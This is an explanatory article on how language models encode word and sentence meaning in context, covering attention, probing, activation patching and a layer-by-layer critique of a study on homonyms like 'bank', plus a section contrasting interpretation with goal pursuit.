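# How language models represent word and sentence meaning in context, and how this differs from pursuing goals

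## Meaning in context, goals, and how each is tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible word is, either as the next word or in a gap. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on language models. Good predictions depend on what the text means, and what a word means depends on the words around it. For example, "bank" means the land at the water's edge when it appears beside "river" and a firm that lends money when it appears beside "loan." Linguists call these meanings word senses. They call "bank" a homonym because its two senses are unrelated, and "mouse" a polyseme because its senses are related (the computer device was named for its likeness to the animal).

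Whole sentences raise the same problem. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and only the order shows who bit whom. English marks the subject of a sentence mostly by position, but Kennington (2026) points out in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a language can also mark it with a particle or a determiner.

Resolving the meaning of a word or sentence in context means using the rest of the text to choose one of its possible readings. These readings cannot always be listed clearly. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of "blood bank", where "bank" arguably has either a sense already listed for the word or a new one.

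When people ask whether a language model "understands" a sentence, they often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that the model encodes the sentence's meaning, so its internal numbers differ depending on which reading is right. The second is that the model uses what it encodes, so changing those numbers would change its output. The third claim, which is much stronger, is that the model selects actions for the outcomes they bring about, as a person does when reading a map to get home.

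### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Programs that process language store words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. In 2013 a team at Google led by Tomas Mikolov released word2vec, a tool that learns one vector for each word from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that turn up in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

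cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. "Bank" has the same vector in a sentence about mortgages as in one about rivers, so the cosine similarity between the two occurrences is exactly 1, and that vector blends both senses. One fix was to learn a separate vector for each sense of a word, but a program still had to solve the original problem of deciding how many senses a word has and which one is used in a given sentence.

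The lasting solution was to give every occurrence of a word its own vector. In February 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released ELMo and described it in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). ELMo starts with a vector for the word and passes it through two networks, one running forwards through the sentence and one running backwards. In "The bank approved her loan", nothing before "bank" shows which meaning is intended, but the backward network has already processed "approved her loan" when it reaches "bank", and can use those words to distinguish a lender from a riverbank. The result, which ELMo produces without needing a list of senses, is a contextual vector, the list of numbers a model holds for a word after mixing in information from other words.

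BERT, which Google released later in 2018, also uses the context on both sides of a word, but with a different kind of network, the transformer. Google trained it by hiding some of the words in a text and having it predict them. Most current chat models are transformers too, but they are left-to-right models, in which each word's vector can depend only on that word and the words before it. This suits a program that writes one word at a time, because the later words do not exist yet.

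The restriction affects where a word's meaning can be found inside such a model. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "bank" is identical in "The bank approved" and "The bank flooded" at every layer (one of the model's successive processing steps), because the words up to that point are the same. If the model resolves the ambiguity, it must do so in the vectors of later words. Likewise, the vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" depends only on "the dog", so it cannot encode that this dog bites someone.

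### One attention step

Transformers mix information between words with an operation called attention. Suppose the text contains "river bank" and the model is about to update its vector for "bank". It multiplies each word's current vector by three matrices, which it acquired in training, and so obtains three new vectors per word: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each available word, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector. This gives one score s per word. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

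w(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + ...]

The output for "bank" is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In a left-to-right model, the sum leaves out every word after "bank".

A toy version with two numbers per word makes the effect visible. Let the first number stand for finance and the second for landscape, and let

- "bank" = (0.5, 0.5)
- "river" = (0, 1)
- "money" = (1, 0)

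To keep things simple, let each word's value vector be the word's own vector, and ignore all other words. If "bank" scores about 0.405 and the cue word scores 0, then the exponentials are 1.5 and 1, and the weights come out at 60% and 40%. With "river" as the earlier word, the new vector for "bank" is

0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

and with "money" it is (0.7, 0.3). The cosine between these two is (0.21 + 0.21) / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.72. The fixed vectors had a cosine of 1. One step of averaging has pulled the two occurrences apart, each in the direction that the context suggests.

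The toy example is much simpler than a real model, whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. A single entry need not stand for a concept as clear as finance. Each layer runs many attention operations in parallel, adds their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and then passes the sum through a small network. A large model has dozens of these layers. Models process fragments of words as well as whole words. The toy example also ignores word order. If weights and values depend only on which words are present, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same result. Transformers therefore also need information about position, which designers build into the vectors or the scores.

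A word's vector can carry information about its neighbours without encoding which sense of the word is meant. The toy vector (0.3, 0.7) contains a trace of "river", and "table" would pick up the same trace if it stood in the same place. In "He left the river and went to the bank to cash a cheque", the word "river" comes before "bank" and suggests a riverbank, so a model that only averaged in neighbouring words would get the sense wrong. Contextual vectors make it possible to encode the right sense, but whether a given model does so has to be tested.

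### Task accuracy

The oldest kind of evidence is how often a model gives the right answer. In word sense disambiguation, for instance, a system has to choose a word's intended sense from a given list. High accuracy on a well-made test shows that the whole system can produce the right interpretation for sentences like those in the test, which is enough for many practical purposes.

Accuracy does not show how a system reached its answers. If nine in ten test sentences with "bank" are about finance, a program that always answers "finance" scores 90%. Because dogs bite men more often than the reverse, a program that ignores word order and picks the more plausible biter will usually be right. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) argue in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that success on diagnostic test sentences in general may come from the competence being tested or from an accidental regularity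 in the data. Test designers can reduce this problem, chiefly by pairing sentences so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer for one of them. Failure is also ambiguous, since a model may identify the correct sense of a word but still answer incorrectly because of the question's format.

### Probes, and what a probe may have learned by itself

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's vectors. To test whether a layer encodes the sense of "bank", they run the model on many sentences containing the word, save the vector for "bank" at that layer, and label each vector "riverside" or "institution". They then train the probe on some of the labeled vectors and test it on the rest, without changing the model. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors contain information that a classifier can use to identify the sense.

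A probing classifier with enough capacity and training examples can learn much of a task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a text as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, with 45 labels in all. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Every "dog" might be labelled an adverb, for example, and every "ran" a comma. These labels have no basis in English, so no language model can have encoded them. A probe that succeeds on the control task must have recognised the words from their vectors and memorised their labels.

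Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from ELMo's first layer, a linear probe (one that only weighs and adds up the numbers in the vector) reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of a thousand units reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because this larger probe could memorise random labels almost as well as it could tag parts of speech, its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on parts of speech fell only to 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6.

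*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word the same label everywhere. In the control, "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, although in English it can be either. The best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, and the task does not much resemble language. The problem is especially serious for word senses, because a probe for "bank" works on occurrences of a single word, and Hewitt and Liang's recipe would give every one of them the same label. A sense probe needs a different comparison, such as the same probe on fixed vectors or on vectors from an untrained network.

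*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, warns against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a property, since the model may encode it in a form the probe cannot read. A more powerful probe might detect the property, but its success would be weaker evidence that the model encodes it. The survey cites work in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to whatever structure the researchers were looking for. It recommends starting with simple probes and treating a positive result as a hypothesis.

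### Information that a model holds and does not use

Even when a simple probe with proper controls shows that a model's vectors encode a property, the model may not use it. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the vectors of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for chance. (These were older networks, not transformers.) Much of the tense information came from the word vectors that both networks started with. When a network of the same type started with random word vectors instead, a probe recovered tense with only about 61% accuracy.

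The direct way to find out whether a model uses a piece of information is to intervene: change something inside the model and see what happens to its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by deletion. They trained a linear probe for a property, took the direction w in which the probe reads it, and removed that direction from each vector h:

new h = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

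Then they trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction too, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then gave the cleaned vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. Since any damage to a vector might hurt prediction, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The figures below are percentages for text with no words hidden from BERT.

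| Property removed | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's word prediction, intact | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
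| Whether a phrase starts here | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

In the last row, a probe could find the starts of phrases 85% of the time, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across all the properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words. However, when they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after random removal. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and no longer need them by the end, which removing the information at the end would not detect.

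Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar split in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the vectors fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.67, but deleting the directions it used did not impair the harder versions of the model. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. In further tests, however, the readable directions seemed to help compute where the attention goes, so the depth information may not be idle. These models are tiny, and large ones may behave differently.

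A probe alone also can't show which of the features it detects affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into finer components and deleted some of them from the language model. Deleting components chosen partly by how strongly they respond to actual text changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the components the probe weighted most heavily.

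### Activation patching

Activation patching is more precise than deletion because it swaps one piece of information for another. A researcher copies a vector from one run of a model into a different run and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method for non-specialists, describes three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum sentence again, but with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector carried information about the landmark and the model used it. Researchers then repeat the swap for every layer and every word position.

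The same design works for word senses. "After lunch she went to the river bank to" could plausibly continue with "fish", and "After lunch she went to the savings bank to" with "deposit". An experimenter can copy the vector for "bank" from the river run into the savings run at some middle layer. If "fish" becomes more probable and "deposit" less, the vector carries information related to the word's sense, and the model uses it. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) measures idioms similarly. It adds up the probabilities of all continuations that fit each reading, figurative or literal, and records how an intervention shifts each total.

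The result of a patching experiment depends on which run the vector is copied from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two tests. Copying a vector from a run with the right behaviour into one without it tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a model needs two components at once to get a word's sense right, restoring either one alone does nothing, while breaking either one ruins the result. If either component can do the job alone, restoring one works and breaking one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Some models also contain backup components that take over when the main one fails, which makes the main one look less important than it is.

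In the "bank" example, a null result would be weak evidence because the word "savings" is still in the patched run, and the final "to" can draw on it directly through attention, bypassing "bank". A positive result would also be ambiguous. The copied vector might hold a resolved sense of "bank" or only a trace of the word "river", and either would make "fish" more likely. Telling these apart requires replacing "river" with other cues, such as "muddy" or "steep", and checking whether the patch still works. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the prompts the researcher chose and does not extend to text unlike them.

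### Interpreting a text and pursuing a goal

All of these methods can provide evidence about whether a model encodes a meaning and whether it uses it, but a model could pass every one of them without having anything worth calling a goal. Resolving meaning maps a text to an interpretation, which is right or wrong depending on how well it fits the text. Pursuing a goal means choosing actions for the outcomes they bring about, and changing those actions when something stops them from working. A commuter who always turns left at the church may be following a habit. If the road is closed and she finds another way to the office, then getting to the office was her goal.

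To test for goal pursuit, researchers instead change the circumstances so that the usual action no longer produces the outcome, and check whether the system finds another action that does. Goal-directedness is a matter of degree, and one measure defines it as the share of a system's capability that it uses towards a given goal. Pursuing a goal is also different from representing one. For example, a model that correctly reads "She went to the bank for a loan" has encoded a fact about the woman's goal.

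BERT is a fair example of interpretation without goal pursuit. Given "She paid the cheque in at the ___", it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, including "bank". It then takes no action, gets no feedback on what happens next, and has no obstacle to work around. Google's researchers trained BERT by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, which explains why it predicts well. But when the trained model fills a blank, it does not compare possible answers by their consequences. One can loosely call accurate prediction BERT's "goal", but this describes its training and does not imply that it will act to protect its accuracy.

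A chess program is the opposite case, because it pursues a goal without using language. It searches possible moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and plays the move that does best. When its opponent closes off one line of attack, it searches again from the new position and finds another. This is about as clear an example of adjusting means to an end as any machine provides.

BERT and the chess program show that a system can have one capacity without the other. Whether the two can be separated within a single language model that has both, as current chat models may well do, is an open question. In a language model agent, a surrounding program carries out the model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it. An agent told to put the red block on the blue one has to work out which block is which and what "on" requires, then choose moves, then change them if the blue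 block turns out to have something on top. The same layers and attention steps do all of this. Interpretation could still be a self-contained stage that the choice of action draws on, or the two could be so entangled that no intervention would damage one and spare the other. Some theories of understanding go further and hold that nothing without goals of its own can understand language at all.

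## One word with two meanings, followed through the layers of a model

The homonym "bank" is spelled the same in a sentence about a river and in one about a loan, so any difference between a model's vectors for the two occurrences must come from the word's position and the surrounding text. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra followed such pairs through every layer of three left-to-right models. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta's Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and 32 billion. All three are much weaker than the models behind current chat assistants.

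Scott and colleagues took homonyms from dictionaries and word lists and added polysemes that gained a newer sense from technology or slang, such as "mouse", "cloud" and "viral". A chat model drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. One pair was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". After filtering, they had about 160 homonym pairs and 90 polyseme pairs for each model.

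### Two measures of difference

The first measure is the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is 0.28 for the two toy vectors for "bank" in the previous section.

The second measure compares what the model expects to come next. If P and Q are the two lists of next-word probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

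D(P, Q) = P(1) × ln[P(1)/Q(1)] + P(2) × ln[P(2)/Q(2)] + ...

with one term for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose only "fish" and "deposit" could follow. If the model gives them 73% and 27% in the river sentence, and 27% and 73% in the money sentence, then

D = 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.27) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ 0.46

The value is 0 when the two lists are identical. It has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as one list gives lower probability to words that are likely in the other.

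A model normally makes a prediction only after its last layer. To get one at every layer, Scott and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens treats the vector from an intermediate layer as though it were the final one. A matrix turns the vector into one score per word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Apart in the middle layers, closer at the end

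The table gives the results for homonyms. Some of Llama's KL values were infinite, so for the two larger models Scott and colleagues ranked the values and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. A rank of 0.89 means the divergence was larger than 89% of those measured across all layers.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
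| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence (mean) | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two occurrences are furthest apart in the middle layers and closer again in the late ones, while the predictions differ most at the end. Polysemes, whose senses are related, behave almost the same way (0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 in GPT-2), so whether a word's senses are related seems to make little difference.

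Scott and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the predictions differ most exactly where the vectors are closest together. The vectors are closer together in the late layers than in the middle ones, but the late distances are still more than twice the early ones in GPT-2 and slightly above them in Qwen. Qwen's distance also rises again in the last layer, to 0.50.

Predictions can move apart while the vectors behind them move together, because softmax responds to the size of the scores, which cosine distance ignores. In the toy example, scores of (2, 1) for "fish" and "deposit" in one sentence and (1, 2) in the other give the 73% and 27% above, and the cosine distance between the two lists of scores is 0.2. Multiplying every score by five leaves the cosine distance at 0.2 but changes the probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7% and raises the KL divergence from 0.46 to 4.9.

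The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt part of the result. Each layer of a transformer adds to the existing vector, so vectors tend to get longer with depth, and these models rescale them to a standard size before applying the final matrix. Scott and colleagues describe the lens as applying the matrix directly to the vector and do not mention rescaling. If they left it out, predictions would grow more extreme from layer to layer regardless of what the words meant. Some of the numbers are consistent with this. A pair needed a divergence of only 0.5 to enter the study, but GPT-2's mean was 16.45. With natural logarithms, that mean implies that the words GPT-2 expected in one sentence were typically about 14 million times less probable in the other. Llama's infinite values arose because its late predictions put nearly all the probability on a single word, which is strange after a word like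 "bank" or "mouse", where a sentence can continue in many ways.

Scott and colleagues also took the cosine distance between the two lists of scores, which avoids this problem. In GPT-2 the distance kept rising to the end (0.101, 0.290 and 0.410 for polysemes). In Llama it rose from 0.51 to 0.65, then fell to 0.55, and in Qwen it fell from 0.71 in the middle layers to 0.61 in the late ones. So in the two larger models the scores became more similar again, much as the vectors did. This measure gives equal weight to thousands of words that nobody would expect next, so it doesn't settle the question either. But the steep late rise in KL divergence is probably the study's least secure result.

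### Swapping one "bank" for another

Scott and colleagues also used activation patching, which does not depend on the lens. They swapped the vector for the ambiguous word between the two sentences of a pair, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most probable next words then matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. The ranges below cover swaps in both directions.

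| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The late figures are the least informative, although they look the most impressive. A left-to-right model computes its next-word prediction only from the last-layer vector of the current word, so replacing that vector replaces the prediction, whatever the vector contains. (Scott and colleagues do not state at which word they read the predictions, but it must have been the swapped word, since replacing a vector in the last layer cannot affect a prediction anywhere else.) An overlap near 1 in the last few layers therefore shows that the experiment worked, but not that those layers hold the word's meaning in some special form.

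The early figures are close to no effect. Scott and colleagues accepted pairs whose top predictions already overlapped by up to 0.4, so an overlap of 0.3 may be what the two sentences shared before any swap. A second measure, the prediction's distance from the original divided by its distance from the other sentence's prediction, fits this reading. For Llama, this ratio was between 0.05 and 0.11 in early layers and between 14 and 24 in middle ones.

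After a swap in Llama's middle layers, about three quarters of the top ten predictions followed the imported vector, even though the later layers could still have used attention to recover the original reading from "steep" or "local" in the receiving sentence. By that depth, the vector for an ambiguous word already holds most of what the context contributes to predicting the next word, and the model uses it.

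It is less clear whether the vector holds the word's sense, because a swap carries over everything in the vector, including grammar. In many of the pairs, the word is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". Different words tend to follow nouns and verbs, so swapping a vector that recorded only the part of speech would still change the predictions a great deal. The filter seems to have favoured such pairs, since it required the two sentences to have clearly different predictions. All three models kept the "arm" pair, but none kept "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "The wooden bat hits balls hard", where both uses are nouns in similar positions. Telling a noun from a verb is part of working out what a word means, but it is easier than telling a riverbank from a lender. Separate results for pairs with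 the same part of speech would show how much of the effect remains without that difference.

### Pairs in which the vectors cannot differ

Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of a pair for patching. This pair cannot work in a left-to-right model, because the sentences differ only after "bank". The cosine distance between the two "bank" vectors is exactly zero, and swapping them changes nothing.

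The pair appears to be a slip in the description, since the paper's supplement does not list it. The supplement's "bank" pair is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", where the cue comes before "bank". The patching set also includes "The viral infection spreads very rapidly" and "The viral video spreads on Twitter", which are identical up to "viral". That pair was not kept for any model, as one would expect if Scott and colleagues checked each pair's predictions at the ambiguous word.

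Scott and colleagues must have used a different check for the larger set, which they used to measure distances through the layers. The supplement lists "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" as kept for all three models, and "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam" as kept for GPT-2 and Llama. The sentences in each pair are identical up to "pen" or "crane", so the predictions after that word have a divergence of zero and could not have passed the threshold of 0.5. Scott and colleagues may have compared predictions at the end of the sentence instead, but they do not say.

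A handful of zeros among some 160 pairs would barely change the medians. The larger problem is that many other sentences in this set put the cue after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has seen only "The" when it processes "bank", so the vector cannot encode a riverbank. It will still differ from the vector for "bank" in "I need to go to the bank", but only because the preceding words differ. Scott and colleagues argue that each vector already reflects the context that settles the word's meaning, which is impossible for sentences like this one. The patching set has fewer such sentences, which is another reason to give its middle-layer results more weight than the distances.

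### How far apart would two uses of the same sense be?

A distance of 0.55 between two occurrences of "bank" means little without something to compare it with. For one comparison, run only on Llama, Scott and colleagues measured the distance between occurrences of an unambiguous word in sentences that use nearly the same words in a different order, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

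| Llama-3.2-3B, median cosine distance | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms in different senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same word, sentence reordered | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

Homonyms were further apart at every layer, so a change of position or grammatical role cannot explain the whole distance. But the two sentences about the cat share nearly all their words, while the sentences in a homonym pair usually share very few. A fairer comparison would take "bank" from two unrelated sentences about money. If those occurrences were also about 0.5 apart, the distance between homonyms would reflect the change of topic and wording, not the change of sense.

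Between the middle and late layers, the distance fell by about 12% for homonyms and about 15% for the reordered words in the control. The late convergence is therefore not specific to ambiguous words, at least in Llama, a point that Scott and colleagues do not discuss.

One published method has the missing comparison built in. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe software that collects a word from Wikipedia articles on different subjects, for instance "current" in physics, economics and geography. For each occurrence it computes a silhouette score,

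s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other occurrences from the same subject and b the average distance to occurrences from the other subject. A score near 1 means that the two groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that a physicist's "current" is no closer to other physicists' "currents" than to an economist's. The manual reports no results, and an article's subject is only a rough guide to the sense of a word in it. Applied to Scott and colleagues' three models, though, the score would show whether the peak in the middle layers belongs to senses or to contexts in general.

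### Earlier measurements and the narrow cone

The idea that vectors become more specific to their context with depth goes back to Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which compared BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. According to Scott and colleagues' summary, a word's vectors in different sentences became less similar in the upper layers. Scott and colleagues' own curves rise and then partly fall with depth, which complicates that account for ambiguous words.

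Ethayarajh also pointed out that cosine similarity can mislead, because a language model's vectors can all lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar. This is called anisotropy. If the cone narrows at some layer, the distances between all words shrink there, including the distance between the two senses of "bank". Scott and colleagues did not correct for this. They cite work on left-to-right models in which the cone was narrowest in the middle layers, which would make the middle-layer peak more striking. But Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, compared randomly chosen words in two older Llama models and found that similarity was fairly steady in the central layers, then rose towards the end. In a model like that, the vectors for "bank" would become more similar in the late layers, as would the vectors for other words.

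*Exploring layer-wise representations of English and Chinese homonymy in pre-trained language models* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) did make the correction, and covered BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. According to Scott and colleagues, it found the same rise and late fall in the Llama and Qwen families, so the cone alone is unlikely to produce the pattern. The senses were furthest apart at different layers in different families, so "the middle layers" is only a rough location.

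Models also differ in how much they depend on any one layer. In their last experiment, Scott and colleagues set a layer's vectors to zero and measured the effects further on. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing early layers almost eliminated the distance between the two occurrences, while zeroing late layers reduced it by about 10% or less. In Llama, the distance never fell by more than about 15%, but the difference between the predictions nearly disappeared whichever layer they zeroed. Llama and Qwen share most features of their design, and Scott and colleagues could not explain why they behave so differently. Zeroing is also an imprecise method, because it removes everything in the vectors, including which word is being processed.

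### A dip at middle depth

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that the middle layers do poorly on other tests of meaning, even if they separate meanings best. The study examined every layer of Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to turn texts into vectors.

One of their tests uses sets of three sentences. A set might contain "a black cat on a red sofa", the paraphrase "a dark-furred cat on a crimson couch", and "a red cat on a black sofa", which reuses the original's words but describes a different scene. A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the third sentence. When Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, the success rate often fell around the middle of the model and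 recovered in the upper layers. Scores on a standard collection of tests for text vectors also fell at roughly 40% to 60% of the model's depth, except on tests of clustering and reranking search results.

They also trained a linear probe to identify the word each vector belonged to. This was easy in the first layers and hardest at middle depth. It became easier again in later layers, then harder near the end.

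The probe result may reflect the same change that Scott and colleagues saw. A probe that identifies the word relies on something that all occurrences of "bank" have in common. If context pushes the vectors for "bank" apart in the middle layers, whatever they share should become harder to find, and the probe should do worse where the distance between occurrences is greatest. This is a conjecture, since nobody has yet measured probe accuracy and distance on the same words in the same model.

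It does not explain why the sentence tests dip too. A likelier reason there is that the distance between vectors doesn't determine how well a probe can tell the senses apart. If the vectors for the riverside "bank" and the financial "bank" are scattered equally widely and the two clouds overlap, two occurrences picked at random will be far apart, but no probe can tell the senses from each other. If the vectors instead form two tight clusters a small step apart, the distance between them is small, but a probe makes no mistakes. Distance can therefore peak where probe accuracy dips. Marques and colleagues make the same distinction between what a trained probe can extract from a model's vectors and what the vectors keep apart without any training.

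The two studies also used different material. Scott and colleagues compared single vectors for words chosen for their ambiguity, in sentences filtered for different predictions. Rizwan and colleagues trained their word probe on running text from Wikipedia, in which most words are not homonyms, and tested meaning on vectors for whole sentences. A layer could separate the senses of "bank" well but still work poorly for comparing a sentence with its paraphrase.

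Training a sense probe at every layer of one model, on the same occurrences for which the distances are known, would settle the matter. Scott and colleagues name this as the next step. The nearest existing result is for Llama 2, which has 32 layers. According to Marques and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on whether a word has the same sense in two sentences and found that layers 6 to 8 did best. Those layers are about a quarter of the way up, well before the dip that Rizwan and colleagues describe.

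### What a model gains from seeing the words that follow

Feng and colleagues measured what a left-to-right model loses because a word's vector can't reflect the words after it. They trained a probe to tell whether the subject of a five-word sentence, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", was a living thing, using the vector of each word in turn. They compared Sheared-Llama, a version of Llama cut down to 1.3 billion parameters, with a variant in which every word could attend to the words on both sides. Other researchers had made this variant by training the model further to fill in hidden words.

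| Accuracy (%) when the probe reads | "The" | Subject | Verb | "the" | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-Llama, left to right | 54.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| With two-way attention | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| With two-way attention and contrastive training | 98.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| BERT (base) | 94.2 | 100 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

In the left-to-right model, the vector for the opening "The" contained almost no information about the subject, because the subject had not yet appeared. Two-way attention fixed this immediately, but the vectors for words after the subject then contained less information about it. Contrastive training restored most of the lost information. This training adjusts a model so that texts with matching meanings get similar vectors and other texts get dissimilar ones.

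The first row also shows that, in the left-to-right model, every word after the subject carried nearly complete information about whether the subject was alive. A study of "The bank of the river was muddy" should therefore read the vectors for "river" and "muddy" as well as the one for "bank". Feng and colleagues also mention that giving the model the same text twice avoids the problem without two-way attention, because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

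Two-way attention by itself did not consistently make word senses easier to tell apart. Feng and colleagues also used the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in two sentences to judge whether it had the same sense in both. Guessing would score about 50%. The left-to-right Sheared-Llama scored 57.5% and the two-way version 51.8%. The versions with contrastive training scored 62.9% and 65.0%, compared with 61.8% for the smaller BERT and 67.9% for the larger one. Two-way attention seemed to help the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (58.2% against 53.6%), but that comparison is less controlled because only the two-way version started from a chat model. The test had only 280 sentence pairs, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance. Feng and colleagues also used only the last layer's vectors, and the results on ambiguous words suggest that this layer may not be the best one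 for telling senses apart.

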